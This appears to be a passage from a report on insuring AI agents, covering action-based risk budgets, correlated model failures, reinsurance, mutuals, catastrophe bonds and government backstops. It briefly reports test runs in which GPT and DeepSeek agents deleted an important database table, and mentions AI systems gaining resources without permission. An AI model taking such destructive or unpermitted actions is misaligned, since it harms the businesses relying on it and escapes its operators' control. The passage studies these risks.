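*Insuring Every Action* measured how large a budget agents needed before the software let through half of their consequential actions. (Most of the tests gave more weight to actions with greater consequences.)

| Test environment | Source of the actions | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | A simulator with five scenarios | 289 |
| Online retail | 30 published records of a GPT-4o agent | 576 |
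| Airline bookings | 30 published records of a GPT-4o agent | 1,014 |
| Database changes | 360 sets of proposals from three models | 6,457 |

The database agents needed a budget 22 times as large as the refund agents did, mainly because a deleted table is much harder to recover than a refund. The figures don't show what a real business would need, because the refund losses are invented and the creators of the retail and airline tests now recommend a newer version. But the ranking makes sense, and a guarantor that gave every client the same budget would stop some agents from doing their work and barely restrain others.

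A slightly larger budget can remove most of the protection. In the database tests, a budget of 6,250 blocked every destructive action. At 6,500, the agents carried one out in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947.

A client that changes its model changes its risk, even if its budget stays the same. When three models worked on a live database, a budget of 500 prevented all losses in 30 runs. With a budget of 6,500, two GPT models deleted an important table in all five of their runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

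### Splitting actions and other ways to cheat

A client might try to avoid charges by breaking one large action into many small ones. Within one account this doesn't work if the software bases each charge on the running total. Let *E* be the account's total so far and Φ(*E*) the charge for that total. The charge for adding an amount *e* is

Φ(*E* + *e*) − Φ(*E*)

The charges for a series of actions add up to the final value of Φ minus its starting value, because the intermediate values cancel. In an example from *Insuring Every Action*, the first $50 of refunds is free and each further dollar costs $1.50. A single $500 refund costs $675. Ten $50 coupons also cost $675, because the first is free and the other nine cost $75 each. If the software priced each coupon separately, all ten would be free.

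Even with equal charges, software with a budget of 500 would block the single refund but let through the first seven coupons, worth $350. The study therefore has the software calculate the charge for the whole group before releasing any coupons. To do this, the software must recognise that the coupons belong together.

The cancellation no longer works across accounts because each account starts from zero. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a company that spreads $1,000 of refunds over ten accounts and pays nothing because the first $100 in each is free. The remedy is to charge for the total across all accounts under common control, so the company pays $500 at the example's combined rate of 50%. The guarantor must first find the connected accounts, including any that belong to related companies.

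The follow-up paper also deals with clients that use an unreliable model or lie about which one they use. If the software can't read an agent's malformed commands, nothing happens and the agent looks safe. In one test, about 36% of commands from the model Kimi-K2.5 were invalid, far more than from any other model. A contract that treated invalid commands as safe and free could reward clients for choosing a worse model, so Chen would send such commands to a person and charge a fee.

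The penalty for a false report about the model must be at least the client's gain from lying divided by the chance of detection. If lying saves $200 and the guarantor catches 30% of lies, the penalty must be at least $667. No penalty is large enough if the guarantor can't detect the lie. A client that switches models during the contract must make a new declaration, which triggers another check.

### Pricing and control from action records

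Xu and colleagues also control risk using agents' actions, but they decide when a review is worth its cost rather than setting a budget. Their method scores each recorded action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it occurs and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The method then combines the scores with the customer's assets and contract terms to estimate the likely claim.

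The group tested this on 25,000 synthetic tasks and 1,000 real records of coding agents. The sharp fall in pricing error described earlier came from the synthetic tasks. But more accurate prices did not change the largest losses, because a premium only determines who pays for them.

The method intervenes when the expected reduction in claims is larger than the cost of intervening. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and a $30 review would catch 80% of such mistakes. The review would prevent an average of $80 in claims, so it is worth the $30. On the real coding records, this approach cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100. It reviewed 18.8% of tasks, whereas a panel of AI reviewers needed to review 51.3% for the same result.

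Xu and colleagues used real records but assigned dollar losses from scenarios based on public incidents, because no insurer had yet published settled claims for AI agents. They also assumed how much of a loss each intervention would prevent, so the 72% saving is calculated from those assumptions. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which supports the labelling rules but not the dollar amounts. The pricing error is low partly because the same rules help determine both the price and the loss it is compared with.

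Predicting failure is a harder test of the scores. On 5,000 coding records, the method ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be accurate enough for deciding which tasks to review first, but it is weak evidence for deciding how much capital to hold.

### When every estimate is wrong together

Suppose the guarantor gives each of its 200 clients a risk budget of $50,000, or $10 million in total. Each client's losses stay within its budget with 99% probability, and a client that exceeds its budget loses the full $1 million. If the errors are independent, about two clients exceed their budgets in an average year, and the guarantor owes at most about $12 million, which it can safely cover with the $24 million it has.

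Now suppose one piece of software estimates every client's charges and, like the shared safety test described earlier, goes wrong for all of them at once. In 99% of years no client exceeds its budget, but in the other 1% all 200 do, and the guarantor owes $200 million. The promise about each client is equally true in both cases, so the sum of the separate budgets doesn't limit the guarantor's total loss.

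A guarantor would probably use the same software for all its clients, since building and testing it is expensive. A model update could then make all the estimates outdated on the same day. Chen also leaves open what happens if a client can choose the actions used to calibrate the estimates. If the guarantor pooled this data, one client could lower the charges for every client.

Adding up accounts under common control doesn't help here, because the 200 clients are unrelated companies that happen to use the same model. A joint budget for all of them would allow ten times too much risk if the software underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, and one busy client could use up the budget for everyone else. The method of Xu and colleagues has the same weakness if it uses one set of scores to choose which tasks to review at every client. Xu and colleagues themselves recommend limits, reinsurance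 or a public backstop for failures caused by a common update.

Running two separately built estimators and using the higher charge would be safer. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 0.01% of the time. The studies of correlated errors suggest that two AI-based estimators would fail together more often than that.

A dollar limit on what AI agents can pay out doesn't depend on any estimate of risk. If a guarantor has 200 clients, and each client's agents can pay out no more than $50,000 before a person checks the payments, total wrongful payments can't exceed $10 million before those checks, provided the software enforcing the limit works. But the software can't limit losses from a deleted patient record or a defamatory statement this way, because neither involves a payment it can count. For those losses, the guarantor still needs a cap in the contract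 or enough money to pay.

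## Passing on losses too large for the guarantor

The guarantor in the running example has $20 million of capital, but a shared failure would cost it $100 million. To honour its contracts in full, without the caps and exclusions described above, it needs someone else to promise the other $80 million.

The guarantor can recover little from the company that supplied the faulty model. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its client's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but the provider's contract limits how much the client can claim. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and CSIS reports comparable terms at Anthropic and other providers, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If each of the 100 affected clients paid $50,000 a year for the model, the guarantor could recover at most $5 million,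 and it has to arrange to pass on the rest before the failure happens.

### How much cover insurers sell

Munich Re insures errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to a company spokesman cited by Hindustan Times in 2026. CSIS reported in September 2026 that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also offers up to $50 million per client, and Armilla up to $25 million. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, plans to sell a separate AI liability policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Ordinary cyber policies can pay less on AI claims than their overall limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that pays only $500,000 on an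 AI claim.

Frontier developers have obtained more cover, but not much compared with the claims they face. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was also considering setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion of investor funds to pay claims, and that Anthropic was using its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A developer can put such funds into a captive insurer, but as CSIS points out, this only divides up the developer's balance sheet and adds no outside money.

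The head of Testudo says that nobody sells these developers cover in the billions. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, says the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity to insure them. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they first build shared incident data, standards and catastrophe models.

Each published limit applies to one client, so the limits don't show how much the market could pay after a shared failure. An insurer that sold 20 policies of $50 million to users of one model would have $1 billion at stake on that model. The guarantor's $80 million is more than any of the specialist limits above but well below what OpenAI obtained, so the guarantor might find the cover by combining several sellers.

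### What the next $80 million would cost

If the shared failure has a 1% chance each year, the expected loss on the $80 million is $0.8 million a year. Whoever takes on this risk will charge more than that. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) calculates the price of catastrophe cover as

price = expected loss + (multiple × expected loss)

It takes multiples of about 2 to 5 from past catastrophe bonds and assumes 4 to 6 for AI, because investors charge more for risks they can't model well.

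| Multiple | Yearly price of $80m of cover | Price per client |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.4m | $12,000 |
| 4 | $4.0m | $20,000 |
| 5 | $4.8m | $24,000 |
| 6 | $5.6m | $28,000 |

At the AI multiples, the guarantor could sell its $1 million guarantee for about $42,700 to $50,700 a year, compared with $58,400 if it raised all the capital itself. As before, these prices assume an 8% return on the guarantor's own capital and leave out expenses. Outsiders can charge less because they also hold hurricane risk, earthquake risk and other investments, so the AI risk is a small part of what they could lose in a bad year.

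The saving depends on the 1% estimate. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year for its proposed AI bonds. At that rate, the $80 million of cover would cost $8.0 million to $11.2 million a year, while raising the same amount of capital would cost the guarantor about $7.9 million a year, including expected claims, if investors still accepted 8%. Trout's estimate for catastrophic AI risk, quoted earlier as 6% to 10% of the limit, implies a price of $4.8 million to $8.0 million for the same cover.

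The guarantor could look for the money in five places:

| Arrangement | Who pays | When the money is available | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsurance | Other insurers | After the guarantor documents its claims | The reinsurer disputes the claim, or owes the same loss to many guarantors |
| Mutual | The members | First from reserves, then from extra charges on members | One failure hits most members |
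| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Once an agreed condition occurs | The condition doesn't match the loss |
| Charge on all developers | Frontier developers | Over several years | Developers lose their money in the same disaster |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, who may recover some of it from the industry | After officials certify the event | Officials and insurers disagree about what qualifies |

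### Proportional and excess reinsurance

In *proportional* reinsurance, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of every premium and pays the same share of every claim. To cut a $100 million loss to $20 million, the guarantor would have to pass on 80% of its business, including ordinary claims it could easily pay on its own.

In *excess* reinsurance, the guarantor pays losses up to an agreed amount, its *retention*, and the reinsurer pays any loss above that, up to its own limit. Here the retention would be $20 million and the reinsurer's limit would be $80 million.

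| Clients that fail | Total claims | Guarantor pays with 80% proportional cover | Guarantor pays with $80m of excess cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10m | $2m | $10m |
| 100 | $100m | $20m | $20m |
| 200 | $200m | $40m | $120m |

Excess cover is more efficient than proportional cover if the guarantor is right that no more than 100 clients will fail together, but works less well if more do. If all 200 fail, the guarantor is insolvent either way, but its clients recover about 90 cents on the dollar with proportional cover, compared with 50 cents with excess cover.

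Reinsurance can also make the guarantor more careful. The deeper safety test described earlier costs $400,000 a year and halves the chance of a shared failure. A guarantor with only its own $20 million at stake would save an average of just $100,000 a year by running it. But if a reinsurer believed the test worked and kept the same multiple, it would cut its price by between $2.0 million and $2.8 million, and the guarantor would then pay for the test. This depends on the reinsurer understanding the test well enough to lower its price.

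The reinsurer pays the guarantor, not the clients, and usually only once the guarantor has documented its claims. A guarantor that pays its first 20 clients in full may have no cash for the other 80 while it waits for the reinsurer. The contract can reduce this delay by letting the guarantor request payment as soon as it agrees a claim.

The two contracts may also define a shared failure differently. In the earlier example, one defect in four products causes losses of $25 million per product. Suppose the guarantor's contracts treat the defect as one cause, but the reinsurer's contract treats it as four events, each with its own $20 million retention. The reinsurer then pays $5 million per event, or $20 million in total, and the guarantor owes the other $80 million. Using the same definition in both contracts avoids this, though the reinsurer may not agree to it.

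Even a willing reinsurer may be unable to pay if it has covered other guarantors against the same defect. Suppose a reinsurer with $300 million has sold $80 million of cover to each of five guarantors. If a model they all depend on fails, the reinsurer will owe $400 million and can pay each guarantor only $60 million. A guarantor should therefore ask how much capital the reinsurer has and how much other cover it has sold on the same model.

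### Whether the insurance industry could pay together

Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may have enough capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident. The warning appears in its registration statement for selling shares to the public, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely such an incident is.

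Adding up all insurers' capital can overstate how large a loss they can cover. Cummins, Doherty and Lo explain why in *Can Insurers Pay for the "Big One"?* (2002), a study of American property insurers. An industry can use all its capital for one disaster only if the losses fall on each insurer in proportion to what it can pay.

Suppose ten reinsurers have $200 million each, or $2 billion in total, and an AI failure causes $1 billion of insured losses. If they shared the risk equally, each pays $100 million and survives. If two of them sold all the cover, each owes $500 million but has only $200 million. Claimants receive $400 million, even though the other eight reinsurers still have $1.6 billion.

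Spreading the risk more evenly solves this problem, but a loss above $2 billion would then bankrupt all ten reinsurers. Their capital also backs fire and hurricane insurance, so people with no connection to AI could lose their cover.

The distribution hardly matters for the very largest disasters. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion and argues that no private pool of capital could cover an AI catastrophe of that size. Trout and colleagues set the limit far lower, regarding losses above roughly $50 billion as almost uninsurable in conventional private markets.

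### Mutuals whose members share the risk

A mutual insurer is owned by its policyholders and can charge them more if its reserves run out, so it may be able to pay claims that an ordinary insurer of the same size could not.

Shipowners have used mutuals since 1855, after a new British law made them liable for injuries and damage that commercial insurers didn't want to cover. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) describes their successors, 12 protection and indemnity clubs that now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Each club pays small claims itself, and all 12 share any claim above $10 million. Together they buy reinsurance up to $3.1 billion per claim, and they have agreed to support one another on larger claims, up to about $9 billion.

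This works because ships rarely sink at the same time. When one owner has a huge claim, the owners of thousands of other ships are still earning the money to pay for it.

Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and human resources. Companies that sell or use enough AI would have to join, which would stop the safest ones from staying out. Each pool would pay claims up to $50 million itself, the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurance would cover the rest.

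Sharing losses would not help the three pools if a defect in a model they all rely on caused a $200 million claim in each. Each pool would pay its first $50 million, and the three would split the remaining $450 million equally, at $150 million each. Every pool would therefore pay $200 million, the same as it would have paid alone. Dividing members by industry diversifies the risk only if different industries use different models, and banks, hospitals and employers often use the same ones.

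A mutual of frontier developers is more likely to work, because each member supplies a different model. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing $1 billion of damage, and they agree to share such losses equally. In any year, the chance of at least one loss is 4.9%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.1%. Each loss costs each member $200 million, which these companies are large enough to pay, so they would not go bankrupt together like the small guarantors described earlier.

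But if one attack technique works on all five models, total damage is $5 billion and each developer pays $1 billion, as much as it would have paid without the mutual. Developers can therefore insure one another against defects peculiar to one model but not against weaknesses that all the models share. The attacks mentioned earlier that work on nearly all models show that such weaknesses exist.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for such a small group. Trout and colleagues credit Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by power companies, with a critical role in the industry's self-regulation. Members that pay for one another's accidents have a reason to inspect one another's safety. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual of frontier developers that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for safety research.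 Dattani works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

Competitors who set standards together could also agree on lenient ones, or use the standards to keep out new rivals. Afroze proposes giving AI pools some immunity from antitrust law, which would make independent oversight of their standards more important.

A developers' mutual wouldn't necessarily help the guarantor in the running example. It would pay claims for which a developer is legally liable, and the developer's contracts cap business customers' claims at a year's fees. The mutual would leave most of the guarantor's $80 million uncovered unless legislators overrode those terms.

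### Catastrophe bonds

With a *catastrophe bond*, investors put up money before a disaster. The guarantor would set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle. Investors would pay $80 million into it, and the vehicle would hold the money in safe assets as *collateral*. Each year, the guarantor would pay the investors $4.0 million to $5.6 million at the AI multiples above, plus interest earned on the collateral. If an agreed *trigger* occurred, the vehicle would use the collateral to pay the guarantor, and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond ended.

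The collateral ensures that the money behind the bonds has not also been promised to others. It also makes the bonds expensive, because investors must set aside a full dollar for each dollar of cover, while a reinsurer can use the same capital to back several unrelated promises. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

AI Frontiers considers three triggers:

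- A *court award* matches the loss well but may take years, while victims wait and investors don't know whether they will get their money back.
- A *measurable event*, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, allows fast payment, but may be a poor sign of whether anyone has suffered a loss.
- An *industry-wide total* of AI losses avoids arguments about who was responsible, but one developer's carelessness could then trigger a payout for everyone.

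Investors could instead pay according to the guarantor's own claims. These payments would match the guarantor's losses most closely, but investors would have to trust it to handle claims honestly and choose its clients carefully.

The mismatch between a trigger and the loss is called *basis risk*. If the guarantor's bond paid out whenever a major model went offline for 12 hours, it might pay $80 million for an outage that cost clients $3 million, then nothing when the model stayed online and gave wrong answers that cost them $100 million. If the bond paid out only when industry-wide losses reached $1 billion, the guarantor would receive nothing for a defect that cost its own clients $100 million and everyone else $700 million.

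If the trigger works in only seven out of ten shared failures, the guarantor has a 0.3% chance each year of owing $80 million that it doesn't have. As with the disputed exclusion described earlier, the 99.5% VaR would not show this.

The market hasn't settled on a trigger for AI, mainly because nobody has found a measurement that is quick, hard to manipulate and closely tied to losses. Instruments can record an earthquake's magnitude within minutes, but a subtle fault in a model's answers may have no obvious start or location. A trigger based on industry-wide losses would need a trusted organisation to add up insured AI losses, and existing incident databases contain little reliable information about costs. AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. This would protect the money quickly,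 but clients would still have to wait for the court's finding to receive it.

AI Frontiers estimates that if five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. That total, shared by all five, is about the size of OpenAI's reported insurance. The article projects that the market will reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulation and investor confidence help.

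It also suggests that the bonds' prices would show how dangerous investors think AI is. Trout and colleagues doubt that prices would be very informative, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Someone would still have to assess the systems before investors could price the risk. A high price might also reflect the timing of the loss, since a disaster bad enough to trigger the bond would probably make AI companies' shares fall too, and investors who own those shares would lose twice. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but they would try to recover the cost by charging more to hold the bond.

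### Charging all developers after a disaster

A government could make every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, which would avoid the need to raise money in advance. Weil calls this shared residual liability. It would make more assets available to pay a court judgment and give each developer a financial stake in its rivals' safety.

The model is the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed liability for American nuclear accidents since 1957. The owner of a nuclear site first uses its own insurance, of about $500 million. If damage exceeds that, all reactor operators contribute, up to a maximum per reactor. Trout and colleagues put the total available from operators at about $13 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the maximum at about $158 million per reactor in 2023, which comes to about $15 billion for roughly 95 reactors.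 But no operator owes more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

A charge on AI developers would have the same delay unless it was large enough to threaten their solvency. Suppose a disaster costs $10 billion, and the law divides the cost among five developers but caps each one's payments at $300 million a year. They would need almost seven years to pay. A public fund could borrow the money, compensate victims immediately and use the developers' payments to repay the debt. The lenders would then bear the risk that developers stop paying.

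That risk is greater than in nuclear power. Utilities can keep selling electricity after an accident at someone else's plant, but AI developers depend heavily on investors' confidence in the technology. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would each owe $2.5 billion instead of $2 billion, perhaps as their own revenue and share prices were falling. Trout and colleagues note that leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, so the damage could spread well beyond the developers.

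A careful developer would also pay the same as a careless one, which is unfair. Regulators could vary the shares according to safety assessments, but they would have to trust those assessments.

### Government backstops

Above some level of loss, only a government can pay. A *backstop* is its advance promise to do so. CSIS points to several precedents, including Pool Re, which Britain created in 1993 after IRA bombings led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Both schemes now apply to some terrorist cyberattacks, but not to accidental failures of AI models.

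Under the American terrorism programme, as renewed in 2019, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. The programme pays only if insured losses across the market exceed $200 million, and it covers total losses of up to $100 billion a year.

If the same terms applied to AI, the guarantor's $4 million of premiums would give it a deductible of $0.8 million. After the shared failure, it would pay that plus 20% of the other $99.2 million, or about $20.6 million in total. The government would pay the remaining $79.4 million, provided the same defect had caused enough losses elsewhere to exceed $200 million. The guarantor has $24 million, so it could charge only the break-even premium and still survive.

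The guarantor would also get this cover without paying in advance. Insurers pay no premium to the terrorism programme, although the Act lets the government recover some of its costs afterwards through surcharges on policies. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. In the running example, free cover would be worth $4.0 million to $5.6 million a year at market prices. A guarantor that relied on it could undercut any rival that held enough capital of its own. The guarantor and its clients would also have little reason to avoid depending on the most popular model.

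The best reply to this objection is that the subsidy already exists. If an AI disaster shut down hospitals or banks, no government could credibly refuse to help, so taxpayers now insure the industry without charging premiums or setting conditions. Trout and colleagues argue that a formal commitment would let the government demand premiums, security measures and transparency in return. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of frontier models, which no private evaluator could produce.

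This argument supports a backstop only if the government charges for it. Trout and colleagues note that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net revenue. That is encouraging, but no American reactor accident has yet exceeded the first layer of insurance, and a few decades without a catastrophe don't show whether the government charged enough for the risk of one.

A free backstop is valuable to companies even if it is never used, and it may lead them to take more risk. Free cover for a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, for example, is worth at least $100 million a year to them. CSIS overlooks this when it argues that an unused backstop would have cost nothing if private insurers turn out to be able to handle AI risk, as the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect.

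Layered coverage reduces the problem by making private companies pay first. According to CSIS, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues outlines an AI version of the nuclear scheme. Private insurance would cover about the first $500 million, an industry pool would then provide an amount in the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. CSIS favours the same structure but wants Congress to prepare it now and decide its size when better loss data is available.

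These layers would not help the guarantor if the $500 million threshold applied to each insurer separately, because the guarantor runs out of money at about $24 million in losses. If the threshold instead applied to losses from one defect across the whole market, the guarantor's $100 million could be part of a much larger total. Lawmakers would then have to specify which insurers receive money from the upper layers and how much each must pay first.

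A more basic difference from nuclear power, according to CSIS, is that a model defect can cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator, whereas a nuclear accident happens at a single reactor whose location officials already know. Legislators could simplify this by making the developer the only party that victims can sue, which Trout and colleagues call *exclusive liability*. The scheme would then have to cover only a handful of developers, but claimants would still find it hard to prove that the model caused their losses.

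The law must also define a qualifying disaster before one happens. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the parties did not settle until January 2024. A backstop with an equally unclear trigger could leave guarantors waiting years for payment, and most would be insolvent before it arrived. CSIS therefore wants Congress to specify the kind of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who decides.

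Legislators can start estimating the size of the layers before they agree on the rest. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government require insurers to price severe AI scenarios, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Such an exercise estimates the cost of a given disaster better than its likelihood, but the cost determines how much money the guarantors would need. A backstop itself looks distant. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that competing AI proposals in Congress are unlikely to advance soon and that liability for frontier AI remains unresolved. Until Congress acts, guarantors have no federal commitment to rely on.

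## Judging from outside whether a guarantee is credible

A hospital that buys a guaranteed AI system can't inspect the guarantor's risk model, and a regulator may not have the staff to check it. Both can still estimate what a claim would be worth after a shared failure if they know the guarantor's capital, its total contract limits, and the share of those limits that one failure could hit.

### A first test of ability to pay

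Payment per dollar claimed = available capital / (total limits × share of limits hit)

If the result is 1 or more, the guarantor can pay every valid claim in full. The guarantor in the running example has $20 million of capital and $200 million of limits. If a shared failure hits half its clients, valid claims come to $100 million and each receives about 20 cents on the dollar. (The earlier figure of 24 cents also counted the year's premiums, which the guarantor may already have spent.)

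| Share of limits hit | Valid claims | Payment per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20m | $1.00 |
| 27% | $54m | $0.37 |
| 50% | $100m | $0.20 |
| 100% | $200m | $0.10 |

Dividing the guarantor's capital by its total limits gives the largest share of those limits that it can pay in full, here 10%. A buyer who knows nothing else can ask whether more than 10% of the limits depend on any one model. The answer is very likely yes, since three providers account for over 80% of deployments.

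The details of the contracts can change the result a lot:

- The share should be measured in limits, not clients. If 20 clients have $5 million limits and 100 have $1 million limits, a failure that hits only the 20 large clients affects 17% of clients but half the limits.
- A cap on all claims from one cause replaces capital in the formula if it is lower. With a $10 million cap, the guarantor pays 10 cents on the dollar, though it stays solvent.
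- Reinsurance counts as capital only if it covers the same failure. With $80 million of sound cover above its own $20 million, the guarantor could pay in full.
- If the average loss is only 40% of the limit, valid claims fall to $40 million and the payment rises to 50 cents.

The test leaves out how likely the failure is because some solvency standards let a guarantor hold very little capital for a failure it considers unlikely enough, and an outsider can't easily challenge that estimate. A guarantee with a low result may still be worth buying, since the guarantor could pay for unrelated failures in full. But the price should reflect the limited cover, and the buyer should plan for the losses it excludes.

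### What the guarantor should disclose

| Disclosure | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| The legal entity that pays, and its capital after setting aside money for known claims | A well-known parent company may owe nothing |
| Total limits, and whether legal costs count towards them | Legal costs outside the limits can use up the capital |
| Limits by foundation model, version, cloud host and safety test | These show the largest share that could fail together |
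| Full wording of exclusions and caps, and how many clients share each cap | An advertised limit may not apply to a shared failure |
| Reinsurers' names, capital, limits and exclusions, and their other exposure to the same models | A reinsurer may owe money to many guarantors at once |
| Claims received, paid, refused and still open | A guarantor can be solvent but slow or reluctant to pay |
| Who assessed the systems, when, with what access and under what conditions | The assessment may be weak or out of date |

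Marketing is a poor substitute for this information. Leung and colleagues found 461 combinations of an AI threat and an insurance product for which they could see the insurer's public position. Insurers appeared to offer cover in 53% of them, but the researchers expect that figure would be substantially lower if they had been able to read the contracts.

The company advertising a policy may also not be the one that pays claims. Specialists such as Armilla and Testudo are managing general agents, which sell and administer policies backed by other insurers' money. Some policies come from insurers without a state licence, and Leung and colleagues warn that this can materially affect a buyer's protection if the insurer becomes insolvent.

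A buyer also cannot rely on a long claims record, because none of the AI products in their study had published figures showing how its claims developed over time. A companion study compared the threats with 3,054 public incidents and found little relation between how often a threat occurred and how many insurers covered it. Seven products covered model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy), for which the study recorded no incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

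Reinsurers need the same scrutiny. New York state law requires certain reinsurers of bond guarantees to have a surplus of at least $35 million and to keep matching reserves. A reinsurer with a surplus of exactly $35 million would meet the first condition, but it couldn't pay the $80 million that the guarantor in the running example needs.

Mortgage insurers show that regular disclosure is practical. Enact (2026) reported insurance on $272 billion of mortgages for the first quarter, and assets equal to 162% of its industry's financial requirements, a margin of about $1.9 billion. An outsider can calculate that Enact had roughly $5 billion against a requirement of about $3.1 billion. But the $272 billion is the size of the loans, and mortgage insurance normally covers only part of each loan, so the payment test should use the amount Enact could owe.

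An AI guarantor could publish totals for each model without naming clients. Clients might object to sharing the details behind those totals, so a regulator could collect the details in confidence and check the published figures against them.

### The rules for bond and mortgage insurers

American bond and mortgage insurers also guaranteed many separate contracts that could fail for the same reason, and they had to follow explicit limits on their exposure. A bond insurer promises to make a borrower's payments if the borrower doesn't. A mortgage insurer pays a lender part of its loss when a homeowner defaults.

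The New York State Senate's *Limitations*, a section of the state's insurance law as revised in October 2023, sets minimum capital for different kinds of bond guarantee. It counts contingency reserves, which are savings for unusually bad years, as capital. The New York State Senate's *Financial requirements* (2014) limits a mortgage insurer's total liability, after reinsurance, to 25 times its surplus (the 25-to-1 risk-to-capital limit).

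| Guarantee | Minimum capital as a share of liability | Liability that $20m supports |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal bonds | 1/300 | $6bn |
| Investment-grade asset-backed securities | 1/150 | $3bn |
| Asset-backed securities below investment grade | 1/50 | $1bn |
| Riskiest bond category | 1/25 | $500m |
| Mortgage insurance | 1/25 | $500m |

The guarantor in the running example has only $200 million of limits, so it would easily satisfy even the strictest of these ratios, but it would pay only 20 cents on the dollar after the shared failure. A guarantor that used the whole 25-to-1 allowance would have $500 million of limits and pay 8 cents. It could pay in full only if no more than 4% of its limits came due. For municipal bonds at 300 to 1, the equivalent figure is 0.33%.

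These ratios can be reasonable when defaults are rare and mostly unrelated, but they don't distinguish between an insurer whose contracts depend on one cause and one whose contracts depend on hundreds.

New York also limits how much a bond insurer can guarantee for a single borrower or issue. For one issue of asset-backed securities, the insurer can guarantee principal of up to 90% of its capital, and sometimes more. An insurer with $20 million of capital could therefore guarantee more than 160 investment-grade issues of $18 million each. It would comply with both the single-risk limit and the 150-to-1 ratio even if every issue depended on house prices.

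A contingency reserve is supposed to help with shared losses. The New York State Senate's *Contingency, loss and unearned premium reserves* describes its purpose as protecting claimants from excessive losses in "adverse economic cycles". A bond insurer must build a reserve equal to half its premiums or a set percentage of the principal, whichever is greater. It has 20 years to build the reserve for municipal bonds and similar debt, and 15 years for most other guarantees. If the required reserve on a group of securities is $15 million over 15 years, an insurer paying in at the minimum rate has only $2 million after two years.

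A mortgage insurer must put half its earned premiums into a reserve and keep each year's contribution there for ten years, although the regulator can allow earlier withdrawals when losses are high. If the guarantor in the running example followed this rule, it would have to double its premium to $40,000 per client, or $8 million a year in total. Half would pay for average claims and half would go into the reserve. After ten years without withdrawals, it would have $40 million in reserve and $20 million of capital, and could pay 60 cents of each dollar owed after the shared failure. If the failure came after one year, it could pay only 24 cents.

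### What failed in 2008, and what claimants received

Ambac, one of the largest bond insurers, guaranteed almost only public bonds from its founding in 1970 until the 1990s. It then began guaranteeing securities backed by home loans, and more complicated securities built from other asset-backed debt. When these securities deteriorated together in 2008, Ambac's expected claims rose while its capital and credit ratings collapsed, according to the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Wisconsin Insurance Report Business of 2013*. A buyer who relied on the ratings would have seen them fall only as the losses emerged.

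In March 2010 the Wisconsin regulator moved Ambac's worst policies into a separate account and put that account into rehabilitation, a court-supervised process for an insurer in difficulty. Ambac still had investments worth about $8 billion to $9 billion. But selling them quickly would have brought low prices, and paying early claims in full might have left too little for claims due decades later.

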